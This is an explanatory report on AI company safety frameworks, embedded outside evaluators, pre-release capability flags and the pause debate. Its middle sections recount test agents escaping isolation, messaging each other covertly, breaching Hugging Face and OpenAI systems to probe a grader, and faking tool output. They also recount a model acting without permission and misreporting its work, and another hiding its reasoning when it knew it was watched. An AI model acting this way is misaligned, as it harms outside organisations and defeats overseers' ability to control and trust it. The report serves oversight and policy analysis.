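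OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back a model when its own staff find problems. But according to Mowshowitz, Altman described it as a normal product decision about a model that would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore little evidence of what management would do with a model that customers wanted and the safety staff opposed.

### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

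Companies' written standards place few limits on this discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

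| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that already exist elsewhere. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development.

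Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, which makes safeguards very difficult to judge. In the earlier hacking example, a tolerance of $20 million a year meant that safeguards had to reduce the harm to at most 35 percent of its level with public access. A company that says only that the remaining risk must be "acceptable" gives its reviewers no such figure. The study recommends pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable target that the company's safeguards must meet once that sign appears.

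The scores measure what companies wrote down. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework promises, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. The study also assessed only whether commitments were present, not their quality. A low score means that outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word, but it doesn't show that the company's models are unsafe. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

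### Outside reviewers

Outsiders can check a company's reasoning in several ways, which depend on the company to different degrees. In its risk reports, Anthropic explains how it thinks a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the risk. When a model reaches its threshold for automated research, Anthropic promises a review by at least one expert, disinterested outside party. The reviewer can challenge the whole argument, but Anthropic still writes the report. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report that an uncooperative company would find hard to game.

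A paid auditor can examine more than the published argument, but has a reason to keep its client happy. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics compare private AI auditors to accounting firms with conflicts of interest. One of Anthropic's planned evaluators, Faculty, belongs to Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each agreed to commit at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. METR avoids this particular conflict by taking its funding from individuals, foundations and public bodies rather than AI companies.

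Government testers have no product to sell and can compare several companies' models. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that the institute contributes expertise to shared standards and does not seek to impose requirements on developers, so a company may still decide for itself how to respond to a worrying result.

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. This offers the best chance of seeing how the company made a decision, and of finding evidence that never reached a report. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulation, in which examiners work inside large banks because outsiders know less about the risks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator, while AI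 companies choose their own evaluators.

### What embedded evaluators have been allowed to see

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Reuters found that the companies then sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, according to the Reuters account in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

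On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares the five arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
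|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what staff tell them |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
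| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of tests for alignment | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other partners have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier would let an evaluator publish without approval, subject to redactions.

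Apollo's assignment at OpenAI resembles reviewing a safety case. It will examine the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The last claim is especially important because having no known attempts means little if OpenAI could not have detected them. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

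Critics say OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz points out that the projects are short, that the assessors can't access the company's Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The three dismissed researchers also consider the agreements a retreat from employee-level access, and warn that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Nathan Calvin calls METR's assignment extremely narrow but considers the projects a reasonable first step.

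OpenAI says its rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, although it says it tries to share these details when they matter enough. These are reasonable grounds for protecting technical secrets, but weaker grounds for keeping assessors away from staff or records of safety decisions, since a company could redact trade secrets before publication.

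Evaluators with generous access can still miss important evidence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. If three of a company's internal records show a serious problem and evaluators have time to read a random 5 percent of all the records, they would miss all three 86 percent of the time. They can do better by choosing what to read, so it matters whether they can follow a lead to another team or an old incident.

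According to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover safety practices. An evaluator assigned to review those practices could compare the test team's original results with what managers and the board received, and report any flag that had been changed to a pass.

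## How the standards performed in practice

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI flagged several models before releasing them. In the same period, AI agents that were still experimental or being tested got into outside systems, and no flag stopped them. The table lists the main cases at the two companies.

| Date | System | Threshold in force | What raised the flag | Before or after the harm | What the developer did |
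|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Tests that could not rule out a crossing | Before release | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry | Precaution | Before release | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | Precaution | Before release | Released it with stricter safeguards |
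| June 2026 | Experimental OpenAI model that entered an Australian Medicare portal | High level, which applied at release | No flag in time | After | Reviewed what its newer models had done in tests |
| July 2026 | Internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which entered Hugging Face | High level, which applied at release | Security alert | Six days after | Stopped the tests and locked away the internal model |
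| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Tests that could not rule out a crossing | Before release | Paused work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The same | Further tests, which confirmed the crossing | Before release | Released it with limited access to its cyber abilities |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI research model that reached the internet during training | Isolation rules from after July | Automated monitor | 15 minutes after | Stopped the training run |
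| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's internal bar for alignment | Tests of whether it stayed within its task and reported honestly | Before release | Shelved the October release |

### Flags before release

The first three flags were precautionary. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards. OpenAI had no definite evidence that ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer for its user, could help a novice make a weapon, but it had prepared for a flag anyway. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company set out its plans for stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level.

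OpenAI had less time to prepare for Astra. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, it decided that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity six months earlier.

Later tests confirmed the flag and show how a developer can resolve doubts about a benchmark score. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

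Because of the flag, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to stop the remaining 8.5 percent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

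OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately tell users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI had to balance making the model more persistent against keeping it within its permissions.

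A capability threshold would not have raised this flag. GPT-6 Astra had already reached OpenAI's highest cyber capability level, so a rule based only on capability would have required much the same safeguards for a similarly capable successor, regardless of how it behaved.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when agents escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour with METR. Their full report (METR, 2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation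 but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before then. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team saw an agent with access it should not have had | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not grasp its significance |
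| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | The company rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None until the next alert |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity | The company stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July |

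An internal team learned that the agents had internet access more than six weeks before the break-in, and the first security alert came two weeks before it. On 27 June the tool worked, and the responders correctly identified the source. The detection chain failed at its last steps, where somebody has to recognise the danger and act. An agent probing computer systems during a hacking test may have looked as if it was just doing the test.

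Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI stopped the tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

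The account of these warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sightings in May, the decision on 27 June and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt adds that the investigators did not assess the safeguards or the planned fixes, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

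Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also objected that the investigators could not question the main model and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, although GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. In one case, the AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI let the investigators return twice when the data was incomplete. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't establish why OpenAI's standard failed.

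### Why the standard did not stop it

One cause is that, below the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards only before deployment. The main model in the breach was never going to be deployed, so a requirement tied to deployment would not have applied to it, however dangerous it was.

OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Its monitors of models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

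Those findings support the view that the gap in coverage mattered. But OpenAI made them after it had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor will usually do better on a case its designers have studied than on a new one.

The test contributed to the danger. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

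OpenAI may also have failed to recognise that the model had reached the Critical level. A model meets that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The technical report says that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and no human directed them. Yet OpenAI describes Astra, which it assessed later, as the first model it has placed at the Critical level.

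One argument for OpenAI's classification is that hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries, and one agent working alone might not have succeeded. But the definition does not limit the number of copies, and a model's developer or a thief could also run hundreds. A standard should specify whether a threshold applies to one copy or to many working together. OpenAI's own framework would have required safeguards during development if the company had judged the model Critical in early July, when it found that agents had taken over an internal service.

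Another cause is that the thresholds measure a model's capabilities, while the breach also depended on its inclinations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in place by May 2026, lists "loss of control" as a risk, including models that evade their developer's controls. But the High and Critical levels for cybersecurity concern only capabilities.

A capability score would not have revealed the break-in either. Most of the agents involved already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject them for cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face, often to find out how the scoring worked, but this did not raise their test scores.

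The behaviour was visible in other records. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as training went on. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Containment also failed, and failed again inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model gained administrator access to some of the company's research systems. According to the technical report, this model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training. OpenAI flagged Astra as possibly Critical 19 days after the incident, before releasing it but after the related model had already done harm.

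### Breaches elsewhere

Less is public about the Medicare portal incident, which Rai describes as an experimental model gaining access to an Australian health system database. A gate that applied only at release could not have stopped an experimental model. This is the only cause that the public record supports with any confidence.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). That points to failed containment. A check before release would have come too late to prevent any of these breaches, whatever the models' scores.

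The publicised cases are probably a small part of the total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Many may have done no harm outside the companies, but they suggest that the Hugging Face breach was not peculiar to one model.

### What OpenAI changed

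OpenAI's response addressed most of the causes. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, whether or not it plans to release the model. For Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. This removes much of the gap between the standards for release and those for development, but it depends on OpenAI correctly judging which models are capable enough to require monitoring.

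OpenAI is adding separate layers of isolation so that agents that break through one still face another. Supporting services must no longer offer an easier way out. According to IT之家, OpenAI believes isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models, so it also relies on monitoring and alignment.

The biggest departure from a capability-gated standard is a set of thresholds for misbehaviour during training. Depending on how serious the behaviour is, staff must contain it immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next one. OpenAI is also testing the alignment of models it uses only internally, and rewarding models that stop when a task is broken or impossible. New incident-response rules specify which signs staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Such rules would have left the on-call staff on 27 June much less discretion.

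In August OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond its current Preparedness Framework. In November it proposed a monitoring condition for a shared industry limit, as reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This condition would address the weakness exposed in July more directly than another test of hacking skill would.

The new safeguards faced an early test on 20 September, when a research model got past its network isolation during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. In the earlier case, the tests ended nearly eight weeks after unauthorised internet access was first seen.

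This was a large improvement, but the response was still slow given that the agent can work much faster than a person. If the September alert was of the most serious kind, staff took about five times the 30 minutes OpenAI allows. The new isolation had also failed within weeks, which supports OpenAI's decision not to rely on it alone.

OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of the tests that told it to write attacks, while Astra never did.

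The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different test, in which Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supplier. The Next Web reports that Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Both results can be right, because Astra may have learned to avoid misbehaving in one kind of test without behaving more safely in general. If a developer bases its next test on its last incident, other people therefore need to design different tests.

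### Why these cases give no detection rate

Any estimate of the share of unsafe models that the companies flagged depends almost entirely on assumptions beyond the counts in this section's first table. The table has five models that the companies flagged before release. It also has three misses if each of the three harmful events had a different unreleased model as its main cause.

| Assumption | Unsafe models flagged | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
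|---|---|---|---|
| All five flags were correct, and there were no other misses | 5 of 8 | 63% | 24% to 91% |
| Only the flags for the two Astra models were correct | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| All five flags were correct, but ten more misses are unknown | 5 of 18 | 28% | 10% to 53% |

The intervals are wide because there are few systems. They are also valid only if the cases are a random sample, which they are not. Companies choose what to test and mostly decide what to disclose, and a case is more likely to become public if a victim notices it.

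Whether some of the precautionary flags were right may never be known. OpenAI confirmed the flag for Astra through further testing. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, so nobody saw what would have happened without them. If no attack followed, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need them. The same uncertainty makes it impossible to calculate a false alarm rate.

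Misses are even harder to count. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach partly because the two companies found matching evidence. A victim with weaker security might have noticed nothing. Rai reports that OpenAI has said it could uncover more incidents. The evidence can also be misleading. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents had faked their tools' output in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators found the fakes easy to notice and saw no successful changes to the underlying records, but a more careful agent would be harder to catch.

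Even with complete records, GPT-5.6 Sol would be difficult to classify. OpenAI treats it as High in cybersecurity and applies safeguards when customers use it, but it joined the Hugging Face attack in a test without those safeguards. Counting it as a success in the first row of the table would raise the rate to 67 percent, while counting it as a miss would lower the rate to 56 percent. It may be better to count each model separately in each setting, because a flag that leads to safeguards in one setting doesn't make the model safe in another.

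All the timely flags concerned models that a company was preparing to release, while the harmful events involved models in research, training or testing. In the best-documented case, OpenAI also had warnings that it did not act on. Monitoring internal work and requiring staff to respond to what it found would have had a much better chance of addressing these problems than more accurate capability tests before release, which would have done little about either.

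METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what drove the behaviour in the most serious ones and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would lead or at least review the investigations. To help estimate a detection rate, the logs would need to include models that are never released and attempts that a safeguard stopped. Investigators would also need to choose which dates to examine, because a review of only the week of a breach would miss earlier decisions that could have prevented it.

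## Conditional standards or a pause: the arguments

The breaches during research and testing strengthen the argument that developers should stop without waiting for a standard to flag a system as unsafe. This argument is older than the standards. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy six months later, and people who agreed that AI was dangerous soon disagreed about whether to support such policies or a pause.

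### The case for conditions

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) estimated a 10 to 90 percent chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, if developers built very advanced systems soon. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a global halt to general improvements in AI, to production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and to research on algorithms that could lead to such improvements.

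Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because most people didn't share his views. Some considered the risks far-fetched. Others expected safety research to keep up, partly because better models would help it, or cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Few of them would back an immediate pause, but all could accept that developers should stop if a test revealed a specified danger. Karnofsky thought that once people accepted the need to prepare for a pause, they could revise the conditions later. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

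However, people may agree to a condition because they expect it never to apply, and they may withdraw their agreement when a model first meets it. Anthropic wrote its own threshold for novel biological weapons, then decided after testing Opus 4.7 that a literal reading was too strict.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its policy, added that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they will accept strict rules for models that nobody has built yet. Fist, Khan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to automated AI research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If pacing becomes necessary, they would specify thresholds first and push companies towards safer work only once a threshold has been crossed. Any preparation has to require few resources or be useful anyway, because the danger may never arrive.

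A company gives up very little when it signs on to conditional standards. The drawback is that once one of its models is flagged, it may have to hold back its best product while competitors sell theirs.

Hubinger also argued that a conditional standard gives a pause a clear end. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for resuming, so they should campaign for companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. If no developer could meet it, the result would be a stop anyway. A defender of the FLI letter replied that the letter already required a demonstration that the risk had gone. The defender worried about the presumption that safeguards would arrive and the pause would end. A company that pauses "until" it believes a model is safe faces the same competition as before, and so has the same reasons to resume early.

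### The case for stopping first

A conditional standard needs tests that work. In 2023, Hubinger thought that evaluators could reliably measure a model's abilities if they gave it extra training and engineered the tests carefully. But he accepted that nobody knew how to show that a model capable of taking control from people would not do so. He wanted standards to leave that part explicitly blank until research could fill it.

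Astra shows why critics doubt that research will fill it in soon enough. OpenAI's tests measured the model's hacking ability well enough to place it at the Critical level, but its behaviour was harder to judge. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

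A pause avoids this problem only while it lasts. Someone must eventually decide whether developers can safely resume. If the tests are no better by then, the pause must either continue indefinitely or end without reliable evidence that resuming is safe.

Supporters of a pause also want developers to prove a system is safe before they build it, rather than leave others to prove it is dangerous. A standard can shift the burden of proof too, through a "cannot rule out" rule, and Hubinger wanted to block the most dangerous models until developers understood them well enough to rule out deception. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when the burden should shift and who should judge the proof. The letter's defenders would shift it at once and let outsiders judge, whereas under company standards it usually shifts when a model approaches a threshold, and the company judges.

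Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that it was hard to rule out catastrophic risk from models only modestly larger than the best ones at the time. Developers have since built far more capable models without a catastrophe, so a pause in 2023 would have held back several years of systems that turned out to be tolerable. It would also have prevented the breaches of 2026.

Some advocates of a pause want companies to act as if they had promised in 2020 to stop development if AI systems showed what looked like deception or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close. Under this proposal, development would stop until safety researchers, at a minimum, agreed on the necessary safeguards and companies put them in place.

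One reply is that nobody in 2020 knew enough to set the threshold in the right place. A model may deceive people in an experiment and still be too weak to do much harm. But a threshold won't stop developers if they can always discard it after crossing it because they now know better. The 2020 argument is better evidence that developers are tempted to do this than that any particular model is dangerous.

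The harshest criticism of RSPs was that they made the race to build more powerful AI look safe. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe accused supporters of RSPs of "safety-washing" that race. They said they had met many people who privately thought progress should stop but publicly endorsed RSPs, which led investors and politicians to conclude that there was an acceptable way to continue and that anyone who wanted to stop was an extremist.

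Readers objected that a person can honestly campaign for a second-best policy, just as someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 may campaign for $15. Karnofsky and Christiano had both said publicly that a well-enforced global pause would be safer. Karnofsky also expected politicians who wanted stricter rules to treat company standards as a minimum. Where politicians wanted no rules, a conditional pause would be better than nothing.

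Conditional standards are most dangerous as cover if a company can earn credit for a promise and weaken it later. The critics had reason to worry about this, because Anthropic loosened its pledge to halt in 2026, more than two years after Amodei had presented RSPs as a prototype for regulation. On the other side, OpenAI's decisions to hold back work on Astra and shelve its successor are evidence that stated conditions can restrain a company, since one without them would have found it easier to carry on.

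### What to pause, and when

*Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarised a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, and reported that none of them would defend the six-month pause in the FLI letter. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, and developers would exploit the accumulated gains all at once when it ended.

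If effective compute kept growing ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a one-year ban on training would create an "overhang" more than twice as large as the increase at which Anthropic used to require a full retest.

Some participants preferred to save the pause until just before dangerous AI arrived, when safety researchers would have the most useful models to study. On this view, the letter came too early. A six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have ended about 20 months before Anthropic's first flag. But choosing the right moment requires a way to recognise it, so this "surgical pause" depends on good tests as much as a conditional standard does.

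Waiting also makes a pause harder to enforce. *AI breakout time* points out that existing models already help researchers build their successors. The more capable the models that a pause permits, the less time a violator needs to build a dangerous one, and the less time inspectors have to notice the violation.

The scope of a pause matters as much as its timing. Karnofsky worried that a ban on large training runs would leave developers free to improve algorithms, chips and finished models, or that the least cautious researchers would move to countries without a ban. He still thought an American law against runs larger than those behind the best existing models would probably do good, if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists could put an upper limit on the risk. He expected harm from a pause imposed by executive order that was patchily enforced and likely to be reversed under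 the next president. He held both views with little confidence.

Other designs combine a pause with conditions. In *Coordinated Pausing*, if one company's model fails an evaluation, the other companies must also stop related work until they have adequate precautions. This removes much of the competitive disadvantage of finding a danger. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats a pause as a stopgap, during which the government could make companies use all their computing power to run models for customers until it had rules for resuming training.

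### Amodei's objections and Mowshowitz's reply

In November 2026 Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He still wants the industry to slow down. His proposed laws would require risk assessments, audited tests and embedded evaluators. They would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself without human help) and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. *The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, describes an earlier essay in which he argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

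Mowshowitz replies that the argument about authoritarian states seems to assume that America, or Anthropic, stops while China continues. He thinks America has a larger lead than Amodei believes, and that the country has ways to manage this risk. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by all the relevant parties. If Amodei would not, the case for continuing must rest only on the benefits of AI and the belief that companies can build it safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief in the essay.

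The benefits of AI are a weaker objection to a pause on training than to an outright ban. Rodriguez notes that people could keep using today's models, which she thinks could still transform science and medicine. But some advances probably need better models, and patients waiting for a treatment would be among those harmed by the delay.

Calling a pause infeasible is different from calling it undesirable, because governments can try to make it feasible. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic itself called for a system that would let governments and developers jointly decide to slow down or pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) defines the aim as keeping the capacity to impose restrictions in case major governments decide that further development is unacceptable. Someone who opposes a pause today could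 support keeping that capacity, as long as the preparations don't make an unwise pause too likely.

Anthropic also warned that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* raises the problem that if outsiders can't verify what a frontier developer has built, other restraints face the same objection as a pause. Amodei's speed limit would be among them, since an inspector who can't detect a training run can't measure its pace.

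### A pause enforced through chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to enforce a pause of about ten years without relying on companies' promises. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, explain how this "hardwired pause" would work:

1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
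2. Factories make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. In one design, the chip has an approved model's weights built into it.
3. Governments find and register the existing training chips, check that nobody is training frontier models on them, and phase them out as the new chips arrive.

The proposal relies on the chip supply chain having very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips. Cheating would also require a lot of hardware. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for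 four to six months. Throughout that time, a violator would have to pretend the chips were doing something else.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is doing so. The two countries don't have to trust each other, but the plan requires a nearly complete register of existing chips and reliable tools for checking what the chips are doing. Engineers are still developing those tools. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

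If the two governments did agree, each would have a reason to keep its word, because cheating for a short-term gain could lead the other to abandon its restraint for years. Eichengreen and his co-authors find the containment of nuclear weapons encouraging. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear states, and mainly credits American power with stopping others. In the debate that Alexander summarised, David Manheim argued that more countries would have built the weapons without international cooperation. Neither side can observe what would have happened without it. But a treaty that only slowed the spread of nuclear weapons would be a poor model for AI if a single violator could do irreparable damage with the technology.

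The proposal acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. In Anthropic's example, training efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a violator could match a run of 100,000 chips with about 11,000 after two years and about 400 after five. If the pause slowed the gain to 1.5 times a year, the violator would still need about 13,000 chips after five years and 1,700 after ten. These figures are only for matching Astra, and surpassing it would take more chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments may also have to restrict algorithmic progress, which is much harder to measure than the number of chips.

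The transition to new hardware is another weak point. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old. Until then, the agreement would rest on monitoring chips that can train models. The paper also reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. If this method works for much larger models, a violator could hide many small groups of chips instead of one large data centre.

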